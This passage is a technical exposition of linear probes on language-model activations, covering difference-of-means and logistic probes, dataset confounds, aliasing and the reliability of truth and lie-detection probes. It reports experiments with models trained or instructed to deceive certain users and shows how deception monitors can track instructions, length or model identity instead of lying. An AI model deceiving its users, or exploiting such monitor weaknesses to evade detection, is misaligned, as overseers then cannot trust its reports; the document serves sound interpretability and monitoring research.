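Weak penalties did better in the worked example because Σ was known exactly. With few examples and thousands of dimensions, estimating the correction introduces errors, and leaving the correction out can work better. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) shows that a classifier built from class averages is asymptotically optimal for balanced Gaussian classes when the class means have equal length and the noise is the same in every direction. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) covers some cases where the variance differs between directions, provided no direction holds a large share of the total. Its bound on the classification error falls steadily as the penalty increases and approaches the bound for class averaging.

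Language-model activations often do have a few dominant directions, so neither result settles how strong the penalty should be. To choose the strength, RAPTOR, the method of Gao and colleagues, standardises the activations, fits logistic probes at a hundred penalty strengths spanning a factor of a million, and keeps the strength that gives the highest accuracy on validation data. It then refits the probe on the training and validation data together and converts the weights back to the original coordinates.

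Gao and colleagues compared RAPTOR with δ and with a logistic probe with the penalty fixed at λ = 1/n. They used six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets covering factual truth, sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm. At the layer that did best on validation data, average test accuracy was 86.6% for RAPTOR, 83.6% for the fixed-penalty probe and 82.7% for δ.

The penalty could change whether logistic regression was more accurate than δ. On CommonClaim, a set of general statements that people had judged true or false, the fixed-penalty probe was less accurate than δ in all six models, while RAPTOR was more accurate in all six. A comparison at only one penalty strength may therefore reflect that choice as much as the difference between logistic regression and subtracting means. Where δ was less accurate, part of the gap may also come from its threshold, which Gao and colleagues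 placed halfway between the class means without fitting it.

They also measured how much each direction depends on the particular training examples. For 18 combinations of model and dataset, they removed a random fifth of the training and validation data, recomputed the direction, and repeated this 20 times at every layer. They then averaged the absolute cosine between the resulting vectors. The median over the 18 combinations was 0.99 for δ, 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed penalty.

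Their theoretical model helps to interpret such numbers. Suppose each fitted vector consists of a shared part of length α and a random part of length σ perpendicular to it, and that the random parts of different fits are unrelated. The cosine between two fits is then about

α² / (α² + σ²),

which is the square of each fit's cosine with the shared part. A value of 0.81 would mean that each fit has a cosine of 0.9 with the shared part. In the experiment, however, any two fits had most of their examples in common, so the measured cosines probably understate how much the directions would differ between independent datasets. Stability also says nothing about whether the direction is the intended one. Removing a fifth of the examples leaves any difference in topic between the classes in δ.

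### Weights are not a description of the classes

A probe can give a nonzero weight to an entry whose average is the same in both classes. In the worked example, the second entry of Σ⁻¹δ is −3.61, even though true and false statements have the same average in that entry. As in the earlier four-point example, the probe uses the entry only to cancel noise. A negative weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that true statements have lower values in that entry than false ones.

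Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain imaging in 2014 and proposed a remedy, the activation pattern. For a probe vector w and activations h, it is

a = Cov(h) w,

where Cov(h) is the covariance of all the activations, from both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe's score, so it shows how that entry tends to change as the score rises.

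For the covariance-corrected direction, the pattern is exactly proportional to δ. The covariance of all the activations is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the means, Cov(h) = Σ + q(1 − q)δδᵀ. Multiplying by w = Σ⁻¹δ gives

a = [ 1 + q(1 − q) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ] δ.

The bracket is a single number, equal to 3.64 in the worked example with balanced classes. The pattern is therefore (7.29, 0), without the misleading second weight. This calculation doesn't require the classes to be Gaussian. For a logistic probe with some other vector, the pattern is only approximately proportional to δ.

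Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how good the approximation is. They had two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, solve reasoning problems step by step, and saved the activation at each generated token. They then inserted each activation into a run in which the model had to answer the same question directly, and labelled it by whether the model answered correctly. They fitted 150 logistic probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, on standardised activations with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. At the middle of the three layers, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

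For each probe, they converted the weights back to the original coordinates and computed the pattern and δ from the same training data. They also fitted every probe five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the questions, and recorded the lowest cosine between any two fits. The table shows medians.

| Cosine between | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern and δ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
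| Weights and activation pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of fits | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| δ, least similar pair of fits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weights were typically 73 to 77 degrees from the pattern, and hence from δ. Part of this angle may come from the standardisation, which divides by the variance of each entry before the fit accounts for correlations. The close match between the pattern and δ is roughly what the algebra predicts for a probe that fits well. This match shows that the difference of means could be recovered from the fitted weights, but it is not independent evidence about what the label measures.

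A probe can be accurate despite such large angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction a model uses to represent a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction a probe uses to read it. If the probe's score has to rise by 1 when the feature does, the cosine between the two vectors is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is therefore small only when that product is large, and the paper shows that the two directions must nearly coincide if both lengths are close to 1. A penalty on the length of w also tends to reduce the angle.

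*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe vector a filter and the difference of means a pattern, and argues for using the pattern to specify a concept. It moves between the two using continuum regression, a family of methods with one adjustable parameter. On Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the type of bird is correlated with the background, results improved steadily as the vector moved closer to the pattern. The case for the pattern is weaker for a monitor that only has to rank examples like those in its training data, since using δ in the worked example reduces the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.86.

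## How topic, length and other dataset differences enter the probe

In the previous worked example, the unrelated feature had the same average in both classes, so it made the scores noisier without changing δ. In real datasets, unrelated features rarely have equal averages across classes. Deceptive replies may be longer than honest ones, and harmful requests may cover different topics from harmless ones. Every such difference in averages becomes part of δ.

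### An additive model

A simple model shows how large that part is. Treat each activation as a sum,

x = x₀ + y t + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + ε,

where x₀ is the same for every example and y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The concept vector t is the change in the activation when the target concept is present. Each f is the vector of some other feature, and z measures how much of that feature an example has. For length, z could be the number of tokens, or simply 1 for a long reply and 0 for a short one. The noise ε averages zero in both classes.

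To find δ, average both sides over the positives, do the same over the negatives, and subtract. The constant x₀ cancels, the noise averages out, and t remains once, which gives

δ = t + Δ₁f₁ + Δ₂f₂ + …,

where Δⱼ is the average of zⱼ among positives minus its average among negatives. A feature with equal averages drops out, however much it varies. Any other feature contributes in proportion to both its imbalance and the length of its vector, so a slight imbalance in something the model represents strongly can outweigh the concept itself. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

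Take a deception probe with activations of two entries. Deception adds t = (1, 0), and a long reply adds f = (0, 3). Three quarters of the deceptive replies are long, but only a quarter of the honest ones are. Then

δ = (1, 0) + (0.75 − 0.25)·(0, 3) = (1, 1.5).

This vector is 56 degrees from the concept vector. Used as a probe, it separates the two classes' average scores by 3.25, of which 2.25 comes from reply length.

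The model assumes that deception adds the same vector to long and short replies. If it doesn't, there is no single t, but an exact identity still separates the two sources of the difference. He and colleagues obtain it from the law of total covariance. Let r be the share of long replies, C₁ and C₀ the covariance between activation and label among long and short replies, ρ₁ and ρ₀ the share of positives among them, and m₁ and m₀ their mean activations. Then

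Cov(x, y) = r C₁ + (1 − r) C₀ + r(1 − r)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

The first two terms compare deceptive and honest replies of the same length. The last term is nonzero only because length and label are correlated. In the example, with equally many deceptive and honest replies, the first two terms add up to (0.1875, 0) and the last is (0.0625, 0.375). Their sum is a quarter of (1, 1.5), as expected for balanced classes. Because long replies are more often deceptive, m₁ − m₀ includes some of the concept as well as length, and so does the last term.

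In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a topic imbalance. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the prompts into five topic clusters. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single cluster. Their vector for each concept was its mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means, which is closely related to δ.

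With the skewed set, the cosine between this vector and the topic direction reached 0.849. When the vector was added to the model's activations, a combined rating of how well the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The rating rose to 0.583 when Xenos and colleagues removed the vector's component along the topic direction. The experiment measured steering, not classification, but the recovery supports the additive picture, in which the contamination lies along one direction and subtracting it leaves the rest of the vector intact.

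The same deletion would turn (1, 1.5) into (1, 0) in the deception example. The deletion requires knowing the direction of the confound, and it removes any part of the concept vector that lies along that direction. In this example the two are perpendicular, so the concept vector is unchanged.

### When the correlation reverses

A probe with a length component may look fine as long as new data have the same imbalance. The trouble starts when they don't. Suppose that a monitor meets terse liars, so that long replies make up 25% of the deceptive class and 75% of the honest one. The new difference of means is (1, −1.5), and the gap that the old δ produces on it is

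(1, 1.5)·(1, −1.5) = 1 − 2.25 = −1.25.

Honest replies now score higher on average than deceptive ones. In general, reversing the imbalance in one feature changes the gap from |t + Δf|² to |t|² − Δ²|f|², so δ ranks the two classes in the wrong order on average when the confound's part of the vector, Δf, is longer than the concept's part, t. In the example, this happens when more than two thirds of the deceptive training replies and fewer than one third of the honest ones are long.

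Marks and Tegmark saw such reversals in the activations of LLaMA-13B. The direction from false to true statements of the form "x is larger than y" was almost opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions were roughly perpendicular. They considered several explanations, including that the model represents truth separately for each type of statement. They favoured the explanation that the model represents truth along with another feature, which correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. They call this misalignment from correlational inconsistency.

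In the additive model, the two datasets then have differences of means t + f and t − f, whose dot product is |t|² − |f|². These vectors are perpendicular if t and f have equal length, and nearly opposite if f is much longer. Their sum is 2t, so combining the datasets should cancel the confound, and Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites did improve transfer. In a related result, *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace in several model families, with one direction for truth in general and another whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated.

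### What the covariance correction can and cannot discount

The covariance-corrected direction does better in the deception example. Let the noise have a variance of 0.25 in each entry. Within each class, the first entry varies only because of this noise. The second also varies because some replies are long and others short, which adds 9 · 0.75 · 0.25 = 1.69 for a total of 1.94. Dividing each entry of δ by its variance gives

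Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.25, 1.5/1.94) ≈ (4, 0.77).

On the data with the reversed correlation, the gap is 4 − 0.77·1.5, or about +2.8. The corrected vector still has a length component, but it is too small to reverse the ranking.

Logistic regression discounts length for the same reason, but it wouldn't find exactly this vector, because a mixture of long and short replies isn't Gaussian. A quarter of the training examples are long honest replies or short deceptive ones. Any weight on length pushes their scores the wrong way and raises the logistic loss. The difference of means just averages them in with the other examples.

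The protection weakens as those examples become rarer. The table gives AUROCs for this model, first on data like the training set and then on data with the correlation reversed.

| Long replies among deceptive / honest | δ, same data | δ, reversed | Σ⁻¹δ, same data | Σ⁻¹δ, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
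| 100% / 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

We can explain these numbers with a decomposition that He and colleagues use. The AUROC is computed over pairs of replies, so we can calculate it separately for each combination of lengths. In the second row, 56% of the training pairs match a long deceptive reply with a short honest one, and δ ranks nearly all of these correctly. Another 38% match replies of equal length, and δ ranks 78% of these correctly. In the remaining 6%, the honest reply is longer, and δ ranks almost all of these pairs incorrectly. Reversing the correlation swaps the 56% and the 6%, which lowers the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.36.

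The corrected vector also gives a negative gap on the reversed data when more than about 87% of the deceptive training replies are long. You can't detect this failure from its score on familiar data, because that score keeps rising as the confound gets worse.

In the last row, every deceptive reply is long and every honest one is short. Length then has no variance within a class, so Σ is 0.25 times the identity and

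δ = (1, 3), Σ⁻¹δ = (4, 12).

The two vectors point in the same direction. On reversed data, the direction (1, 3) has a gap of 1 − 9 = −8. Logistic regression can't discount length either, because every long reply in the training data is deceptive. It can discount a confound only if that confound varies within a class.

Penalising the weights also reduces the protection against the confound. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the directions as a single family, and the penalty moves the vector towards the δ end of that family. With the 75% and 25% shares, an added variance c above 1.1 makes the corrected vector rank the reversed data backwards. A strongly penalised logistic probe is therefore nearly as exposed to the confound as δ.

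### Separable data

On separable data, an unpenalised logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin separator. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a probe can use a correlated feature even if the concept alone classifies every example correctly. They start with a clean classifier that uses only the concept and look at the examples closest to its boundary. If the correlated feature agrees with the label on those examples, tilting the classifier slightly towards that feature moves them further from the boundary. The other examples start further away, so a small enough tilt still widens the margin. The clean classifier is therefore not the maximum-margin separator.

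A maximum-margin probe can use a second feature even when the concept alone separates the classes. Suppose the positives are (1, 1) and (2, −1), the negatives are (−1, −1) and (−2, 1), and the first entry is the concept. The vector (1, 0) separates them with a margin of 1. The points closest to its boundary are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the sign of the second entry matches the label, so giving that entry some positive weight widens the margin. Among boundaries through the origin, the vector (2, 1) gives the widest margin, 1.34. But it would give a new positive at (1, −3) a score of −1 and misclassify it.

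The second entry has the same average in both classes here, so δ = (3, 0) gives it zero weight and would classify the new positive correctly. Whether the fitted probe is safer depends on how the feature varies across the whole dataset and on which examples lie near the boundary.

An image experiment suggests how much fitted probes rely on correlated features. *Probing the Probes* trained logistic probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, on activations of the vision model ResNet50. For each object, the researchers then trained a second probe to separate pictures that the first probe had wrongly flagged as containing the object from ordinary negatives. Although the second probes were trained without any pictures of their object, they still classified it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probes. Their vectors had an average cosine of 0.62 with the standard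 ones.

Part of that similarity comes from the procedure, which selected the false positives because the first probe scored them highly. Even so, 74% accuracy without any examples of the object shows how well its usual surroundings can substitute for it. Each probe had only 50 positive and 50 negative training images, and every training set was linearly separable.

### Comparing like with like

If the confound is known, and varies within both classes, a simple change to the difference of means removes it. Compute the difference separately at each level of the confound, then average:

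δ_strat = average over levels g of [ mean of positives at level g − mean of negatives at level g ].

In the deception example, the difference is (1, 3) − (0, 3) = (1, 0) for long replies and (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0) for short ones, so the stratified difference is (1, 0), the concept vector. If deception affected long and short replies differently, the stratified difference would be a weighted average of the two effects, and its direction would depend on the weights.

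Contrast pairs are the extreme case of this idea, with each pair as its own level. Whatever the two members share cancels exactly, but any systematic difference between them remains in δ.

In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means probes to grade the questions cancer patients type into a search box for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. The probes use the output vectors of text-embedding models. To cancel topic, the researchers subtracted the vector of a low-grade question from that of a high-grade question on the same topic. Such a partner existed for 79% of the high-grade medical examples and 54% of the psychological ones. The matching failed for topic sensitivity, where no example had a partner and 82% had to be compared with the average of all low-grade questions, which were mostly administrative.

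Topic explained 81% of the variance in the topic-sensitivity scores, compared with 12% of the variance in the medical urgency scores and 22% in the psychological urgency scores. Řeháček and colleagues concluded that their sensitivity probe distinguishes clinical from administrative questions. The contrast between the three probes overstates the effect of the missing pairs, because sensitivity is defined by a question's subject and would follow topic to some extent under any method.

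The class label can also be a confound when researchers build a vector by contrasting activations from a model's successes with those from its failures. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that if the failures are mainly in one class, the vector mostly captures the difference between the classes. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the vector is then close to the mean activation for "entailment" minus the mean for "contradiction". One remedy the paper lists is again a form of stratification, balancing successes and failures within each class.

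### Empty cells

With a two-level confound, the stratified difference needs examples in all four combinations of label and confound. It is undefined under perfect correlation. If every deceptive reply is long and every honest reply is short, for example, there are no deceptive and honest replies of the same length to compare. No other calculation on the same data can replace that comparison, because the data fix only the sum t + f = (1, 3). The solutions t = (1, 0), f = (0, 3) and t = (0, 3), f = (1, 0) fit the data equally well.

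A nearly empty cell makes the stratified difference imprecise. Out of 1,000 replies split evenly between the classes, a 99% correlation leaves about five long honest replies and five short deceptive ones. The variance of the stratified difference is then about 25 times what it would be with four equal cells. A strong correlation is manageable if the dataset is large. In the X-ray collection that He and colleagues studied, only 170 of 19,237 images showed a chest tube without a collapsed lung, the condition that tubes usually treat. Those 170 were enough to compare patients with the same diagnosis.

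Researchers can often fill the missing cells by generating new examples. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) did this, though it studied scores for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than probes. A published method had identified heads that seemed to produce socially biased answers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the map of heads that responded to unfair answers had a correlation of −0.95 with a map of heads that responded to answer length. Unfair answers in the data were short and fair ones were long, so length looked like the real explanation.

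Alam then asked the same 60 questions with instructions to answer at length or in a single sentence, which produced the long unfair and short fair answers that had been missing. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained 1% of the variance in the heads' scores, so the length explanation failed despite the near-perfect correlation in the original data. A strong correlation with a possible confound therefore still needs to be tested by experiment.

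Another confound remained in the same test. Among the one-sentence answers, the unfairness label agreed in 59 of 60 cases with whether the answer named a social group. This was partly by definition, because the labelling rule counted an answer as unfair only if it named one of the groups. Changing the length of the answers therefore can't remove the link.

### Perfect aliasing

Statisticians call two effects aliased if an experiment's design makes them impossible to tell apart. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) applies the term to probes, calling two candidate labels perfectly aliased when they agree on every training example. Jayabahu was trying to interpret a truth probe that scores below chance on a model trained to deceive. One possible interpretation is that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

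The study uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so that the answer doesn't always correspond to the same letter. The game has four kinds of trial:

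| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A truth probe fitted only on ally trials uses the first two rows, where the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. Training a probe for the prescribed answer on these trials would produce the same vector, because the labels would be identical. Only rival trials can show whether the vector is better described as a probe for truth or for the prescribed answer.

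On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Every pair that the probe ranks correctly for one label is a pair it ranks incorrectly for the other, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu confirmed the identity to within rounding error for 751 combinations of experiment and layer. The identity follows from the labels alone, so this check tests the code rather than the models.

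The main experiment used Google's Gemma-2-9B, trained with reinforcement learning to play the game well. It answered truthfully to at least 99.8% of allies and falsely to every rival. Jayabahu fitted logistic probes to the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. One kind of probe was trained on ally trials only, and the other on a mixture of ally and rival trials with the true bit as the label. Jayabahu then tested both on the same held-out rival trials. The table shows their AUROCs for the truth at the final layer, along with results for other models.

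| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, average of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

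By the identity, the probe that scores 0.006 for the truth in Gemma scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. In the last two rows, the trained models gave all rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the probe fitted on allies still ranked mostly by truth. Under aliasing, then, the training labels can't determine in advance how a probe will behave on new data.

### Why a score below chance does not show that the truth was lost

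A probe should score near chance if the activations no longer contain any information about the bit. A score of 0.006 is far from chance, so the activations clearly still contain something related to the bit.

That something could still be only the prescribed answer, since negating it gives the truth on a rival trial. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial helps to rule this out. Its training labels agree with the prescribed answer for allies and contradict it for rivals, and no linear combination of the prescribed answer and the user's role can reproduce that pattern. In four reward-trained models, this probe's final-layer cosine with the first probe was between 0.53 and 0.59, so it isn't the first probe with its sign reversed.

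The additive model may explain these results. Let t be the vector for the true bit and a the vector for the prescribed answer. The difference of means is t + a on ally trials and t − a on rival trials. When rival trials are projected onto t + a, the gap between the class means is |t|² − |a|², so the ranking reverses if the model represents its answer more strongly than the truth. This fits the finding that the ally-fitted probes which failed at the last layer had reached 1.000 at earlier ones, since a model prepares its output in the late layers. However, the experiment did not test this explanation directly, and it used logistic regression rather than differences of means.

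Jayabahu claims only that the below-chance scores other researchers have reported for deception probes are not enough to show a loss of information, not that aliasing explains them. Refitting a probe for each prompt can also create reversals that don't appear with a single fixed probe.

### Limits of the experiment

The mixed probes were trained on 700 examples and the ally-fitted ones on about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare them at equal sample sizes, so the experiment shows that the bit can be recovered, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The records also lack scores on held-out ally trials, which would have shown whether one vector works for both roles.

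A more serious limit is that the bit appears explicitly in the prompt, so a perfect score may mean that the probe reads a copy of the input rather than what the model believes. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers under a rule that varied between trials. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, but no model learned through reward to deceive reliably in this version. The combination of a near-zero ally-fitted score and a perfect mixed score has therefore been shown only with stated bits.

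The remedy also needs examples of deception with known true answers. Someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may have only the equivalent of ally trials, which would leave two cells empty.

Many datasets are less extreme, and the degree of aliasing can be calculated. Consider a probe trained to tell an honest instruction from a dishonest one, with every question asked under both. Its label says which instruction the model received, but the researcher may want to know whether the model lied. If the model lies at rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the dishonest one, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree on a share

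γ = ½ [ (1 − d_h) + d_d ]

of the trials in which the dishonest instruction calls for a lie. For Llama-3.1-8B, with lying rates of 11.8% and 68.8%, γ was 0.785. For Gemma-2-9B, which obeyed both instructions every time, it was 1.

Only trials where the labels disagree can show which label the probe tracks. If γ, the fraction of trials where the labels agree, is 0.95, collecting 25 such trials takes about 500 trials in total. If γ is 0.99, it takes about 2,500. If γ is 1, the labels never disagree, so collecting more trials doesn't help.

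## Familiarity, likelihood and compliance in probes for truth and lying

Few datasets have the perfect aliasing just described, but in many collections of facts, other properties match the label "true" on most examples. True statements tend to be more probable than false ones, and models more often answer correctly about subjects that were common in their training text. When the statements are a chatbot's answers, the true ones are usually also the ones that follow its instructions. A truth probe may therefore respond to likelihood, familiarity or compliance. Researchers have tested each possibility using examples where that property and truth differ.

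### Likely text and true text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to whole statements. In four of their datasets, Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth value and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The table shows the results.

| Statements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| City X is in country Y | 0.85 |
| City X is not in country Y | −0.63 |
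| Spanish word X means Y | 0.95 |
| Spanish word X does not mean Y | −0.89 |

The sign changes because "not" reverses the truth of a statement but has little effect on which word the model predicts next. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is still France. In the additive model, likelihood's contribution to the difference of means therefore changes sign. A probe that had learned only likelihood would rank false negated statements above true ones.

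Marks and Tegmark deliberately trained probes to detect text likelihood. They used their "likely" dataset, which contains 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token according to LLaMA-13B. The probes were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where true statements are less probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

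Probes trained on number comparisons transferred well to the Spanish translations, but a probe for likelihood also does well on them, so that test alone can't distinguish truth from likelihood. Testing on negated statements can. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the training data, most of the improvement was on the negated translations.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the transfer results against a surface baseline, a classifier that uses only the words and short word sequences in each statement. After training on number comparisons in both directions, this classifier scored 0.49 on the Spanish translations. The published probes of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models scored 0.97, so shared wording doesn't explain that transfer.

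Wording may explain one of the failures. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier scored 0.00, and the 13-billion-parameter model's probe did little better at 0.07. The larger model's probe scored 0.55. The classifier had presumably learned that statements beginning with a large number tend to be true, but "smaller than" statements that begin with one tend to be false.

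Unusual wording can also make text unlikely without changing its meaning. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered true and false statements, used perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is for a model) to gauge how unfamiliar they had become, and tested probes on the altered versions. It concludes in its subtitle that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

### Recalling an association

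Marks and Tegmark suggested that models may also represent concepts between surface wording and truth, such as the "close association" between Beijing and China. A probe for close association would do well on most factual questions. When a person appears often in a model's training data, the associations the model recalls are often correct, but it has to guess about someone who never appears there. Correct answers therefore come disproportionately from successful recall, so the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers includes the difference between recalling and guessing.

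The two differ when a model recalls a real association that doesn't answer the question. Barack Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, which helps with a question about where he lived but produces a wrong answer about where he was born. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated errors of this kind from plain guesses. They tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 incomplete factual sentences built from Wikidata, such as "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of".

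For every wrong answer, they ran the model again while blocking attention from the tokens naming the subject, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, because it depended strongly on the subject. Otherwise they called it an unassociated hallucination. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

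They then trained probes to distinguish correct answers from one kind of error at a time, with 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples per class. The table shows AUROCs averaged over five random splits.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on subject tokens | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
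| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The last row uses only a count of page views and no information from the model. For LLaMA, this count separates correct answers from unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the best probe's 0.93. Much of the performance in that column could therefore come from detecting how well known the subject is rather than whether the answer is true. When Cheang and colleagues compared correct answers with associated hallucinations, page views were useless and the best probe reached only 0.69.

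An overall score would obscure this gap. Unassociated hallucinations made up 84% of LLaMA's errors, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on them and 0.69 on associated hallucinations would have an AUROC of 0.89 over all errors. Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular, so a detector tested on obscure people could miss more errors when users ask about famous ones.

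The activations showed the same pattern. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-token activations of unassociated hallucinations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues' explanation is that when the model retrieves little about the subject, the activation mostly reflects the sentence template, which many prompts share.

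Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. But their labelling rule counted a hallucination as associated only if it depended on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so the associated hallucinations were bound to resemble correct answers somewhat. They acknowledge this for their attention results, and point out that disturbing the activations of the subject or the last token also affected both groups similarly. The 0.69 is also above chance, so with recall held roughly equal, the last-token activation still contained some information about correctness, at least in these two small models.

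### Recognising a name

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) deliberately trained a probe on familiarity, as a counterpart to the likely-text control. The dataset has 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia popularity, and 240 invented names. The invented names match the real ones in token count, so that the probe could not use length to tell them apart. Brzezinka asked twelve models questions of the form "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." The probe, a logistic one, used the activation at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer.

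Brzezinka trained the probe to separate names in the three most popular levels from the invented names, then checked whether its score also rose with popularity among real names. The average rank correlation was 0.57 in Bielik-11B, a model developed for Polish, and at most 0.11 in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, which aren't specialised in Polish. Exposure to Polish text seems to explain the difference, since further training on Polish raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one base model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another.

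In Bielik-11B, the share of correct answers rose from 6% at the lowest popularity level to 68% at the highest, so a researcher who trained a probe on that model's correct and incorrect answers could easily end up with a familiarity probe and report it as a truth probe. The mistake would become clear in Qwen3-14B, because its activations also separated real names from invented ones, but it answered only 16% of questions correctly even at the highest popularity level. It usually gave a confident wrong answer instead of declining.

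Familiarity is still useful for predicting errors. In both models, it improved predictions even after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type, so it is a reasonable signal for deciding when a model should look something up. But it can't show that a model knows the answer and is saying something else, as a lie detector must.

### Instructions to be honest or to lie

Researchers usually get lies for training a lie detector by telling a model to lie, so the lying and truthful examples also differ in their instructions. Jayabahu tested what probes trained on such data respond to by inserting replies that stated nothing about the secret value and so could not be lies. The probes still separated trials where the model was told to be honest from trials where it was told to deceive. On the models' own replies, such probes did not consistently rank lies above truthful answers.

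The source of the text can cause the same problem. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, trained a detector on numerical summaries of deceptive and honest text instead of on activations. It caught 89% of deceptive text when the evaluation mixed text from several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

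### Fifteen personas that contradict the facts

In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues published the broadest test so far of what earlier lie probes respond to. They asked three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, to play 15 characters who reject well-established facts. Five come from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer; five from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five from history, such as a medieval physician.

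Every question had a yes-or-no answer that the persona would get wrong. A Ptolemaic astronomer, for instance, had to say whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once in character, in a short sentence that clearly implied yes or no. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave the true answer as the assistant and the false one in character, and the first author checked every case by hand. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses, since each of the three models answered every question twice.

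They call an answer a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, meaning the position the assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To measure this belief, they sampled five answers to each question under the ordinary assistant prompt. In the AUROCs below, true answers are the positive class.

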